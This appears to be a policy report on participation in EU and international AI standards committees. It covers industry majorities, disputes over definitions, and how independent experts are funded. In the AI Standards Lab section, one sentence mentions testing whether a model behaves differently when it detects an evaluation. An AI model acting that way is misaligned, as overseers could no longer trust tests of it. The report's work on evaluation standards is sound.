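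Tests might be the best candidates. One team would submit a method for measuring, say, how reliably a vision system recognises pedestrians, and others would try to build a system that passes the test but fails on the road. A successful attempt would be publishable and would show the committee a loophole that a developer might use. Testing is also where Blind and Kromer's respondents most wanted help from research.

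The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a break. A cipher's designers state roughly how much computation an attacker should need, so an attack that needs much less clearly succeeds. There is no such number for "appropriate" human oversight, so judges might disagree about whether a reviewer who overrules the system once in 1,000 cases provides real oversight. A competition would therefore suit drafts on accuracy, robustness and parts of bias much better than those on quality management or human oversight.

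AI tests also go out of date in a way that ciphers usually don't. Developers can train on public questions, and a test that was hard for one generation of models may be easy for the next. Organisers could keep some questions secret or ask for methods that generate new ones. They would also have to give entrants access to suitable models, because a test that works on a small open model may fail on a large commercial one.

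JTC 21 and SC 42 don't choose test methods this way, but a researcher can copy part of the model without them by publishing a test under their own name, inviting attacks, and then bringing the surviving version to a working group. If the standard cites the paper, the researcher also gets a visible connection to the final text. A funder or a NIST-like agency could run a small, similar competition and offer the results to the committees. The committees wouldn't have to use the results, so entering would be less attractive than it was in cryptography, where NIST had promised to standardise at least one winner.

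### How nonprofits prove results to funders

Nonprofit staff usually don't need citations to keep their jobs, but their employers need grants, and funders reasonably ask what the last grant achieved. A change in a standard is harder to show them than a report or a public database.

Suppose a nonprofit proposes that providers let an outside team test every high-risk system before release. After a year of discussion, the draft requires tests by people "independent of the development team, where appropriate". A national delegation had asked for something similar, and two companies had supported a weaker version. The nonprofit might deserve credit for the whole clause, for the word "independent", or for nothing, since the delegation and companies might have got the same result without it.

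The confidentiality rules prevent a funder from checking such claims against the comments and minutes, but consensus would make attribution hard even if everything were public. Members accept a text more readily if they feel it belongs to the group, so a nonprofit that claims credit for a clause may annoy the people whose support it needs for the next one. Some of its best work may also leave no trace in the finished standard, such as when an expert persuades the group to reject a loophole.

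A nonprofit can collect some evidence of its contribution without breaking any rules. It can publish its position before the working group starts drafting, then compare that position with the enquiry draft and the final standard. The comparison shows whether the text moved closer to that position, though not why. The nonprofit can also report any named role it held. Public thanks from the standards body, such as the credit that CEN-CENELEC gave ANEC for its work on EN 18286, show that an organisation took part seriously but don't identify what it changed.

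The number of meetings attended or comments accepted would be a poor measure for funders to use, because both are easy to inflate. An expert who corrects 50 punctuation errors will have more accepted comments than one who spends six months on a single important definition. It might be better for the funder to agree in advance on two or three provisions that matter and have someone with committee experience assess them afterwards. That person would still need legitimate access to the drafts, perhaps as a member of a mirror committee. Without an arrangement like this, a nonprofit has good reason to spend its money on reports published under its own name, even if it thinks a committee seat would do more good.

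### Why a company has less to prove

A company that sends a delegate doesn't have to convince an outside funder, because it can benefit directly from the standard. If the standard includes a test the company already runs, the company doesn't have to pay for a new one. Suppose this would save €500,000. An active expert costs €80,550 over three years by the earlier estimate, so the company would break even if the delegate had about a one in six chance of getting that test adopted.

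A company's delegate can be worth the money even without changing the standard, because a company that learns early what the standard will require can start redesigning its product before its competitors do. A nonprofit that sends a delegate learns the same things, but it has no product to redesign and can't share the draft with the public it wants to protect.

Individual delegates may not get much personal reward either. In a survey of engineers at two German carmakers, financial rewards played no part in their contributions to standards, and career rewards mattered less than satisfaction in the work. In this they resemble the researchers at BAM. The engineers can do this work during working hours because their employer expects to gain from it. A university or nonprofit has to pay for the same hours but has no product that the standard could make cheaper to sell.

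## Who takes part and how much independent experts change the text

Companies probably send more people to standards committees than universities and nonprofits do, because they have more to gain from a seat. But available counts of JTC 21's members differ on whether industry is in the majority. These counts are also a poor guide to influence, because most listed members never write any of a committee's text.

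### Members, attendees, writers and voters

A member of JTC 21 can skip its meetings or attend them without writing anything, and a person with no vote on a standard can write much of it.

The committee had about 200 experts in September 2025, and more than 1,000 people followed its work at national level, according to its chair, Hallensleben. In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Mélanie Gornet (2025) found 218 people on the list of Working Group 4 alone, which covers foundational and societal aspects of AI and which she had joined. Many of them probably did very little, since members face no penalty for inactivity and some join only to read the documents and report to their employers. SC 42 has inactive members too. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* has the note "no further response" for several people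 who had offered to contribute.

More than 160 people attended JTC 21's plenary in Stavanger in May 2025, in person or online. ETUC reports that they included observers from Canada and Japan, Commission officials and staff of the standards bodies, so the number of experts was lower.

Far fewer people write the standards. An academic whom Gornet interviewed thought that about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. The officer who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory said that about twenty people follow the work in a national committee and at most five write. Both figures are guesses by insiders, but they suggest that one hard-working expert can make up a noticeable share of the people drafting a standard.

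National bodies cast the votes. In SC 42 each country has one vote, but in CEN and CENELEC the votes of larger countries count for more. The Annex III organisations have only a "right of opinion", a formal way to state their position. At a CEN and CENELEC event in January 2026, ETUC said that it rarely uses this right and that the right has "limited teeth". To affect a vote, ETUC has to persuade national bodies, and it pointed out that it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 member countries.

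### Why the counts of JTC 21 disagree

In early 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of 143 people who appeared to be members of JTC 21. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society.

The group had no official list of members. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other members had named in posts, and found a few more through sources such as speaker profiles. It could not confirm every membership, and it missed members who don't mention the committee online. It saw no reason to expect some kinds of member to advertise their role more than others. But consultants seem to have a good reason to advertise theirs, because they sell their knowledge of standards, so they may make up a smaller share of the committee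 than of the count.

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC chairs, surveyed members from 14 to 31 March 2025. According to ETUC (2025), the survey asked about nationality, gender and the interests that members represented, and the task group planned to compare the answers with attendance at plenaries. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry experts were still the majority. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

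The results are on the committee's internal platform, and the Commission did not give the number of respondents or the share in each category, so outsiders can't check the claim. It could still be consistent with the other count, because the result depends heavily on how consultants are categorized.

Suppose the same 143 people had filled in the questionnaire. Of these, 78 came from companies and consultancies, leaving 65. Suppose also that the 29 of those 65 who fall outside the categories above all answered as public officials or independents. If just seven of the 24 consultants had also described themselves as independent, the non-industry side would have had 72 people, a majority. If all 24 had done so, it would have had 89, or 62 per cent. A self-employed consultant could honestly tick "independent", though whether many did is not public.

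The two methods also reached different people. A task group that exists to widen participation probably gets more answers from civil society than from company employees who only monitor the drafts. Membership may also have changed, but probably not by much in a few months.

Gornet's figures are based on the official list for Working Group 4, so they don't depend on people advertising their membership. She looked up each person's main affiliation and concluded that about three quarters came from the private sector. However, she counted only government and academia as public, which put consumer groups and think tanks on the private side. People from multinational companies alone made up almost a third of the list.

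Companies' own employees therefore probably make up between a third and half of JTC 21. Most European firms in Corporate Europe Observatory's count had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

### The French, British and Dutch committees

The national committees matter more for votes, and the figures on their membership conflict less. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three of them and found an industry majority in each.

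| Group | Source of the names | Industry | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JTC 21, 143 people (Corporate Europe Observatory) | Online profiles | 55%, including consultancies | 16% academia and think tanks, 9% civil society |
| JTC 21, questionnaire | Members' own answers | Less than half | More than half |
| Working Group 4, 218 people (Gornet) | Official list | About three quarters private, including consumer groups and think tanks | About a quarter government and academia |
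| France | National committee's list | More than half | 18% academics and researchers, 4% civil society |
| United Kingdom, 89 people | National committee's list | More than half | About 20% academics, 2% civil society |
| Netherlands, 52 people | National committee's list | 58% | Fewer civil society groups than branches of Philips |

Civil society is weakest in the bodies that vote. In Britain it had two members out of 89, although membership is free there.

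Companies also hold some of the most useful positions. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations at plenaries, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on and can't replace it with an employer's. But discussions often go beyond what the committee prepared, so the head has to improvise. One JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages everyone else to object.

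A company that has joined through several countries can also make its view look like broad agreement. The academic Gornet interviewed described presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from different countries object within ten seconds, all of whom worked for the same team leader. An anonymous expert, who may have been the same person, told Corporate Europe Observatory a very similar story, also involving seven people. Other people told both Gornet and Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen this kind of coordination, so it probably happens, but nobody has measured how often.

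Independent experts may have more influence on the drafting than their small numbers would lead one to expect. Many company members are there only to monitor, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory found that the few people from civil society were very active in the working groups. Small participants can also take the lead. The head of a small company, who spent about 300 hours a year on one working group, told Gornet that the balance of power with large groups changed once people saw who was "holding the reins" on a subject.

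### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, for both SC 42 and JTC 21. An anonymous expert who sits on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies had pushed hard to make the standard the quality management standard for the AI Act.

Its supporters had some good arguments. A single text for the whole world is cheaper to write and easier for companies to follow. One of Gornet's interviewees also defended its lack of technical detail, saying that the standard doesn't become obsolete when the technology changes because an organisation has to set its own performance requirements, document them and show that it has met them.

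Hallensleben objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products. A consumer representative told Gornet that standards of this type weren't strict enough. The worry is that a company could set itself an easy target, meet it and receive a certificate. The academic who had described the seven objections thought ISO/IEC 42001 contained so little because industry had written most of it. The same academic warned that making everyone follow it could put small companies out of business.

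JTC 21 compromised by starting a new project, which became EN 18286. The committee went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest.

Independent experts probably don't deserve most of the credit. In 2023 the Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded that important parts of the international work did not fully match the Act. The Commission then ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and it could have refused to cite a standard that merely copied it. Without that support, independent experts who made the same objections might well have lost. The opposition also didn't come only from independents, since Hallensleben works for Resaro, a company that helped start a project to measure the quality of AI systems.

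Independent experts may have changed the wording of the replacement. ETUC contributed actively to the standards on quality management and risk management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. As with ANEC's contribution, this doesn't show which clauses changed.

The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, and late standards were one reason why legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The people a stricter standard should protect therefore have to wait longer. JTC 21 nevertheless agreed in May 2025 to hold a ballot on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, though adoption would not give it the legal effect of EN 18286.

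### The dispute over the definition of risk

The disagreement about how to define risk was part of the same dispute, but it also affected other standards. ISO's definition includes both good and bad effects on an organisation, whereas the Act's definition covers only harm.

Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants. The system saves €500,000 a year but rejects some qualified people because of their age, and the company expects to pay €50,000 in compensation. Under ISO's definition, the company could reasonably conclude that the system helps it meet its objectives. Under the Act's definition, it has to consider how likely applicants are to suffer harm and how serious that harm would be, and the savings don't reduce that risk.

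The expert who sits on both committees made this argument to Corporate Europe Observatory, warning that ISO's definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

It isn't clear who raised the objection first, or whether the expert who described it was independent. The argument was also much easier to win because the Act defines risk. Any member could cite that definition, and the Commission would probably have rejected a draft that ignored it.

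An independent expert could still have been useful by noticing the problem early. A working group that corrects a definition in its first draft has to change only one paragraph, but if the Commission finds the mistake after three years, the group may have to rewrite every clause that depends on it. Catching the mistake early is valuable even if the final text would have been the same, but this contribution is almost impossible for outsiders to see.

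### Definitions that independent experts failed to change

Independent experts have had less success where they have less support in the law. The academic Gornet interviewed complained about the definition of transparency in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2023. The academic said the definition covers an AI system's outputs but not the system itself, which suits companies that don't want to give anyone access, and thought a European standard could no longer use a different definition. JTC 21 did depart from ISO on risk, but the Act's list of definitions includes risk and not transparency.

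The same expert criticised two other definitions for giving almost no information. ISO/IEC 22989 defines performance as a "measurable result". A standard in the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality defines how representative a dataset is by the number of representative elements in it. By May 2025, national bodies had nevertheless voted to adopt four parts of that series as European standards.

Some of Gornet's interviewees blamed large companies for such vagueness. They described companies that opposed numerical measures by arguing that the field wasn't mature enough, removed important words through comments, or spent three hours on one paragraph until other experts gave up. These accounts come mostly from the companies' opponents. Gornet interviewed 16 people between April and October 2024. Ten of them had joined through the French national body, and she thought many of the 16 were using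 the interviews to promote their positions.

Independent experts disagreed about how much the standards should specify. Computer scientists, mostly academics, wanted as much technical detail as possible so that companies couldn't find loopholes. Some civil society experts preferred to make companies explain and document their decisions, because they didn't think a standards committee should decide how much harm to fundamental rights is acceptable. On that point they were close to companies that wanted to set their own thresholds. AI safety researchers who specialise in testing would probably side with the computer scientists, so they can't assume that every nonprofit on the committee will support them.

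Civil society representatives told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. They are well placed to know, but they have an interest in saying so. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, was more cautious and wanted to see the results of the votes first.

### SaferAI's two drafts

SaferAI is the clearest example of an AI safety nonprofit that has gone beyond sending comments. James Gealy leads its standards work. According to his OECD profile, he spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where his work included testing and launching spacecraft that resupplied the International Space Station. Experience of safety engineering in other industries may be as useful in a committee as a background in machine learning.

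Gealy co-leads JTC 21's work on the risk management standard, prEN 18228, which is meant to help companies comply with Article 9 of the Act. By May 2025 the working group had sent a committee draft to ballot, and it then had to deal with the 1,300 comments. While the quality management standard was in public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* expected the risk management standard to follow soon. Portail Qualité still lists it as under development in a document that already includes the published EN 18286.

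ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which Gealy edits for SC 42, covers benchmarking and red-teaming of advanced large language models. Benchmarking means measuring models on a fixed set of tasks, and red-teaming means trying to make them behave badly. TS stands for technical specification, a document that ISO and IEC can publish when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard. The AI Standards Hub lists the subject and Gealy's role but not how close the text is to publication.

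SaferAI can therefore have the most legal effect through the risk management standard, which is less directly about its main concern. That standard could give companies a presumption of conformity, but only for high-risk systems. TS 42119-8 covers the models that worry many AI safety researchers most, but it is voluntary. It could still become important if governments or customers required it, or if the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models and JTC 21 started from it.

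A project leader can influence a text in ways that an ordinary member can't. When 40 comments ask for changes to the same clause, the project leader proposes a new version, and the group discusses that version instead of 40 separate ideas. If the proposal is reasonable, tired members may accept most of it. But the project leader shares the job with at least one other person and has to find wording that the whole group can accept. Members would soon object to a project leader who just wrote down an employer's preferences.

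The public record shows that other experts trusted someone from an AI safety nonprofit with this work, which is an achievement, but not yet that the standard is better as a result. If the enquiry draft of prEN 18228 contains an unusual requirement that SaferAI publicly proposed first, that would be fairly good evidence of influence.

### Whether industry should have so much weight

The Commission defended industry's central role in its reply to the Ombudsman. Companies have the expertise needed to turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and they are the main users of the standards. A committee without them might require a test that takes six months for every software update, or one that no existing system could pass. Even an interviewee from outside the large companies who wanted those companies moved out of national delegations admitted to Gornet that they know the processes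 and can "get things done".

An expert from a small company told Gornet that small firms usually want specific instructions, while large ones prefer more freedom. A vague standard hurts a large company less because it can pay lawyers to show that it complies in some other way. An independent expert who wants clear requirements may therefore find allies among small companies.

These are good reasons to have companies on the committee, but they don't show that companies need a majority. If a test won't work, engineers from five firms can explain why as well as engineers from fifty can. Expertise also settles only some questions. An engineer can work out how often a hiring system rejects qualified women, but that doesn't determine what rate the committee should allow. The women the system rejects will never use the standard, yet they have at least as much at stake as the company that does.

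Companies do not always send their technical experts. A representative of one large technology company told Gornet that its delegates worked full-time on standards and were not "extremely specialised" in technical subjects, though they knew enough to follow the discussion and could draw on the company's know-how. An academic who researches robustness might know more about it than anyone else in the meeting.

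Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, argue that the problem runs too deep for better participation to fix. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their proposal for a "twin track". Standards bodies would keep work that mainly concerns product compatibility or minimum levels of health and safety. Where a product puts its provider's interests in direct conflict with other people's, or where the rules are politically contested, the Commission would take charge and issue common specifications after a more open process.

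Their proposal would deal with the voting power of national bodies with industry majorities, which extra independent experts can't remove. But someone would still have to write the specifications, and several of Gornet's interviewees doubted that the Commission had the technical knowledge. They expected it to ask the same JTC 21 experts. One thought this might still be an improvement, because the Commission could choose people it trusted. Another worried that the Commission would abandon the consensus that gives standards their legitimacy. Independent experts would probably be useful under either system, but if the Commission were in charge, they might not need to spend years in committee first.

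### Who counts as independent

An expert can meet the definition of independent without being neutral. A trade union lawyer will argue for workers, and an AI safety nonprofit has its own aims. It can also be hard to find out whether an affected firm funds an expert's salary or committee seat.

A self-employed consultant clearly isn't independent if an AI developer pays her by the day to attend meetings and defend its position. If she instead attends at her own expense but earns half her income advising AI developers on compliance, she may still avoid proposals that would annoy her clients. She might also benefit from a complicated standard, since more companies would need her help. The head of the small company whom Gornet interviewed openly told potential customers, "We are writing the standards that will regulate you", and offered to help them comply.

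Other members often can't tell which kind of consultant they are dealing with. Most of JTC 21's working groups now expect experts to display their employer during meetings, but a consultant can display the consultancy's name and not the client's. Some of Gornet's interviewees said both Chinese and American companies use consultants this way. Other consultants may have no such client. Shaw, for example, would be counted under "consultancies", although her proposal would reduce industry's influence.

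Counting consultants with undisclosed clients as unknown would be more accurate. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, 38 per cent of members would then come from companies, 45 per cent would come from elsewhere and up to 17 per cent would be unknown, so neither companies nor the other groups would have a clear majority.

Suppose a university pays a professor's salary and an AI developer provides 30 per cent of the laboratory's budget. If the developer's money covers the professor's travel to plenaries or pays someone else to teach during meetings, the company is helping to pay for the seat, and the professor isn't independent. If it pays for two doctoral students who work on something unrelated, the professor meets the definition of independent, but may still hesitate to propose a test that the company's product would fail, especially if the grant is up for renewal next month. A small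 grant that ended three years ago would be much less of a worry.

According to Gornet, many academics in standards work have several affiliations, partly because they need other income to support this work. She recorded only each person's main affiliation, so some people listed as academics in these counts may also work for a consultancy or company.

A rule against all company money would exclude many of the machine learning researchers whom the committees need. Requiring experts to disclose their funding would exclude fewer of them. The code of conduct doesn't stop experts from naming their own clients and grants publicly, so an organisation that funds an independent expert could require this as a condition of funding.

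## Who pays for independent participants

An active independent expert costs nearly €27,000 a year under the earlier assumptions, and more than four fifths of that is salary. Some universities and public institutes cover the cost by letting staff do committee work in paid hours. Otherwise the money has to come from the EU budget or private foundations, unless the experts work unpaid.

### EU grants to the Annex III organisations

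The EU gives the four Annex III organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year, based on yearly averages the European Commission reported to the Ombudsman.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These sums cover all of their standards work, of which AI is only a part. ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four full-time posts at €100,000 each. If active participation in JTC 21 is a full-time job, as Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said, AI alone would take more than a quarter of the grant.

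ANEC, ECOS and ETUC receive operating grants, which support their general running. SBS receives action grants, which pay for agreed activities. The Commission awards both types of grant under longer framework agreements. The organisations can spend the money on technical work in committees, policy work and informing the public, and must report back. Funding grew between 2015 and 2023 as new laws gave them more standards to follow.

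According to the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system, EU money covers most of what these organisations spend on operations, member coordination and reporting. The grants seem to help less outside the European committees. The organisations still struggle to contribute to international standards, and they think patchy participation at national level, where the voting power lies, weakens them in Europe too.

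An AI safety nonprofit needs more than good experts to get this status. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) recognises organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests or social interests. Each must aim to represent that interest in European standardisation and hold a mandate from national organisations in at least two thirds of member states, currently 18 countries. A research institute with one office doesn't represent anyone in this sense. Even a coalition of AI safety groups from 18 countries would have to argue that it represented consumers or social interests, where ANEC and ETUC are already established.

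5Rights (which works on children's rights online), Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit are all active in JTC 21 but are not Annex III organisations, so they have to find funding elsewhere. The Commission has also funded separate projects to help civil society and small firms take part, and these may be a more realistic source of money for an AI safety group. A researcher who mainly wants to be heard could instead join ANEC's Digital Society working group, which briefs the experts who represent ANEC in JTC 21.

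### StandICT fellowships

StandICT is probably the easiest funding for an individual to get. It is an EU-funded programme that pays experts for short periods of work on digital standards. For the call that closed in April 2026, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists awards of up to €10,000 for up to nine months of work and up to €5,000 for up to three months. Nobody can receive more than €50,000 in total during the programme's current edition.

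Applicants must live in the EU or in a country associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or apply through an organisation there. British researchers qualify, but researchers living in the United States generally don't. Newcomers can also apply, and the 2024 rules included a mentorship programme that paired new experts from small firms with established fellows (StandICT.eu, 2024).

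Each edition of the programme is named after the year it ends. StandICT.eu reports the totals for the 2026 edition, which held nine calls between May 2023 and June 2025. StandICT.eu's *Open Call 1* and *Open Call 2* give the results of the first two calls of the 2029 edition.

| Calls | Applications | Awards | Awards in AI | Share of awards to academia and research | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
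| 2026 edition, nine calls | 961 | 342 | 66 | 29% | €2.92 million |
| 2029 edition, first call | 165 | 75 | 15 | 21% | €657,482 |
| 2029 edition, second call | 143 | 78 | 34 | 23% | €675,953 |

The number of AI awards more than doubled in the second call because the organisers aimed it at JTC 21 and the standards the Commission requested for high-risk systems. The 34 fellows are a fairly large intake for a committee of about 200 experts, although some may work only in SC 42 or elsewhere.

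Academics receive less than half of the money. In the second call, small firms received 32 per cent of the awards, IT consultancies 23 per cent and large companies 4 per cent. If academics received the same share of the AI awards as of all awards, they received about eight of the 34. StandICT therefore pays for European expertise in general, and a fellow is not necessarily independent of the firms that a standard affects.

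On the earlier assumptions, an active expert's time, travel and fees cost about €20,000 over nine months, so the largest award covers half. The average award in the second call was smaller, about €8,700. A commenter costs less than €5,000 over the same period, so an award could cover the full cost of that role.

The bigger weakness is that the awards are short. Five full awards in a row would reach the €50,000 limit and last 45 months, long enough to work on a standard like EN 18286 from start to finish. But the expert would have to win five times, in calls that each funded roughly half of the applicants, and the calls would have to open at the right times. Some people manage something similar. *Following the Fellows* (Muscella, Osimanti and colleagues, 2023) reports that one application in the last call of the 2023 edition was withdrawn because the applicant had already reached the limit,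 which was then €60,000.

The programme was still running in 2026. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists a total budget of up to €4.2 million, and the first two calls awarded about €1.3 million. If the €4.2 million covers the whole edition, roughly two thirds of the money was left for later calls.

### Foundations that support consumer and rights groups

Private foundations have paid for some of the consumer movement's work on AI standards. From 2022 to 2024, the Mercator Foundation funded a project by ANEC and the consumer organisation BEUC that encouraged other civil society groups to join the committees. ANEC then set up its task force of nine consumer experts with money from the European AI & Society Fund, which pools donations from several foundations.

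The nine experts came from eight countries, including Germany, Spain, Cyprus and Bulgaria. They met in Brussels in April 2025, received training, and talked to officials from the Commission's AI Office and staff of CEN and CENELEC.

Spreading nine people over eight countries gives ANEC some of the reach that a multinational gets from its subsidiaries. But ANEC planned to run the task force only until the end of 2025, so the funding may have ended just as the training was starting to become useful, unless the experts' own organisations then took over the cost. ANEC's description of the project doesn't state the amount of funding, so it is hard to say how much of the experts' time the fund paid for.

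ANEC also received money for a shorter training session, lasting two and a half hours, in October 2025. The project included a checklist that civil society groups could use during the public enquiry to examine draft AI standards for fundamental rights problems. A checklist is a sensible thing to fund with a small grant because groups can use it after the grant ends and without joining a committee.

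### Grants from AI safety funders

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists a $200,000 grant to the AI Standards Lab for work on AI standards and risk management frameworks. Open Philanthropy, which advised the foundation and is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Based on the earlier figures, $200,000 would pay for about two active experts for three years. The notice doesn't give the grant's length or any conditions.

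Unlike the EU, a private funder can support an American, pay a full salary, or back work on general-purpose models before the Commission has requested any standards for them. It can also commit for five years. But it can just as easily change its priorities, and an organisation with one large funder may then have to leave a committee halfway through a draft.

SaferAI advertised for a full-time standards researcher in 2026. On the earlier assumptions, employing one directly for three years would cost about €300,000, well above the whole grant to the AI Standards Lab. The security of such a post can't be judged from the job advert, because it depends on which funders provide SaferAI's income, how much each gives, and when their grants end.

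Money from AI safety funders sometimes has links to the industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, a company that any standard for general-purpose models would affect. A Good Ventures grant is still not company money, and there is no sign that the investment influenced this one. But an expert on such a grant would do well to disclose the link before a company delegate brings it up in a meeting.

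### The AI Standards Lab's volunteers

The AI Standards Lab separates writing a contribution from sitting on the committee. Volunteers rewrite findings from AI safety research as text for a standard. A committee member can then submit the text and defend it.

According to the Lab's notice, *Research Volunteers*, reviewing other people's contributions takes two to five hours a week, and writing one takes five to ten. Authors work from a style guide and need some basic knowledge of AI and of safety or quality engineering, but they don't have to be experts on the research they summarise. The Lab also presents volunteering as a possible first step towards joining a standards organisation.

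This makes clever use of people who can't attend meetings. Ten volunteers at five hours a week work more hours than one full-time employee, and none of them needs a membership or a travel budget. A doctoral student who would graduate before a standard was finished could still write a useful page on, for example, how to test whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

Working drafts are confidential, so volunteers outside the committees can't read them. Their text therefore has to be general, and the member who submits it has to fit it to the current draft's wording. The member also has to answer objections to text someone else wrote. Ten productive volunteers could easily produce more text than one member has time to defend, so the number of committee members probably limits the Lab's influence more than the number of writers does.

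The Lab's main public product is a long catalogue of risk sources and risk management measures for general-purpose AI, which its researchers published in October 2024. They released it into the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it without asking permission. This avoids most of the copyright problems that arise when someone submits another person's text to CEN and CENELEC. It is hard to find out how much of the Lab's work has ended up in a standard.

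The Lab was hiring analysts for JTC 21 in early 2024. Its call for volunteers and the notice of its grant are undated, so they don't show whether the Lab is still active in late 2026. Prospective volunteers should ask which committee members currently submit the Lab's text, since the Lab's model depends on them.

### Continuity, independence and access to SC 42

| Model | Continuity | Independence from the funder | Reach into SC 42 |
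| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU grants to Annex III organisations | Regular grants over many years | The Commission pays and also assesses the standards | Limited; they must apply to each committee |
| StandICT | Nine months at most per award | Fellows choose their project, but within EU priorities | Good for people already in a national body |
| Foundation projects such as ANEC's task force | About a year | The foundation chooses which projects to support | Possible through national bodies |
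| AI safety philanthropy | Depends on renewal | Often relies on one or two funders with strong views | Open to researchers in any country with a national body |
| Volunteers | People can leave at any time | High for volunteers, lower for the organisation behind them | Depends on who submits the text |

Only the Annex III organisations regularly have funding that lasts as long as a standard takes to write, which helps to explain why they hold several of JTC 21's leadership roles. It is hard to volunteer as convenor for three years on a nine-month award. Even so, 26 per cent of the fellows in StandICT's second call were chairs or convenors, or shared those jobs, though many of them presumably had an employer who paid the rest of their salary.

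The Annex III organisations criticise the Commission quite openly even though they depend on its money. SBS attacked parts of the Commission's reform proposal within days. It also can't dictate what the organisations say in a working group. Their dependence is a greater risk when the Commission decides which activities to fund, because an organisation can't easily keep an expert on a subject that nobody will pay for.

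StandICT gives experts the most help with international work. In the 2026 edition, 90 fellowships supported work in ISO/IEC committees and 64 supported work in CEN-CENELEC committees, although only some of the 90 were for SC 42. Some fellows in the 2023 edition worked in SC 42's groups on trustworthiness and on use cases. Even in the call that focused on JTC 21, 67 per cent of the fellows' activities were in global standards organisations. A fellowship doesn't include a committee seat, so fellows have to find one separately.

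An independent expert could combine several of these sources. A university might keep paying a professor's salary while StandICT paid for travel and a few days of teaching cover. A foundation might fund the months between awards. The professor would then depend less on any one funder, but would have to write several applications and reports for a role that already takes nine hours a week.

### What the October 2026 proposal would change

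The regulation the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026 is meant to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). EN 18286 took less than four years even with its delays, so the target is less ambitious for AI than it sounds. Four years is still much longer than a StandICT award or a typical project grant lasts.

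The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation, including by academia and civil society as well as small firms and public authorities. This could help a researcher whose national body has no exemption for private institutes. But a standards body might meet the duty by waiving fees and holding meetings online, without covering the researcher's salary.

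Standards bodies would also have to publish a list of all stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek open-technology organisation. If the lists named individuals and their affiliations, outsiders could settle the argument about how many members come from industry, and academics could show a promotion committee that they had taken part. Lists of organisations alone would be of little use to those academics and would leave a consultant's clients hidden.

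Standards developed under EU law could also be free to read in dedicated repositories, so people would not have to request each one from the Commission.

Two further changes concern who writes the rules. The Commission could ask other standards organisations to contribute for urgent or highly specialised needs. Some, such as IEEE, let people join without a national body, so a researcher in Boston might get a more direct route into European standards. The Commission could also make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. In principle, that could give legal weight to a document like the one on testing large language models that SaferAI's standards lead is editing for SC 42. The Commission would first have to decide it wanted such a document.

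### Criticism of the proposal

Small-business groups worry that the reform would shrink the role of organisations like theirs. In a joint statement published in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation said the proposal seems to limit their role to standards that the Commission has requested in support of EU law. They asked legislators to keep funding both the organisations and the experts they send to European and international committees. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) repeated their call for stronger representation.

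If the three groups have read the text correctly, the limit would matter a great deal for AI. SC 42 doesn't write its standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission hasn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. ANEC or ETUC might therefore find it harder to use EU money for the international debates that later shape European drafts, or for work on the most capable models. The three groups acknowledged that the proposal doesn't spell out how the limit would work, so legislators could still fix it fairly easily.

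Their other objection is that free standards will add costs for parts of the system, and they don't want that money taken from support for experts. This is a reasonable worry, because national bodies such as DIN depend largely on sales of standards. If those bodies lost income from harmonised standards and governments didn't replace it, they might charge more for committee seats, which would make it more expensive for researchers to help write standards.

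Critics also disagree with the Commission about how much should happen outside CEN and CENELEC. The three business groups fear fragmentation if the Commission relies too readily on common specifications or on newly designated standards organisations. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ welcomes the new organisations but shares the concern about common specifications, and points out that another pending EU law sets out a different procedure for them. A nonprofit with one standards expert would struggle to take part if three organisations were discussing the same subject at once, while a large company could send someone to each.

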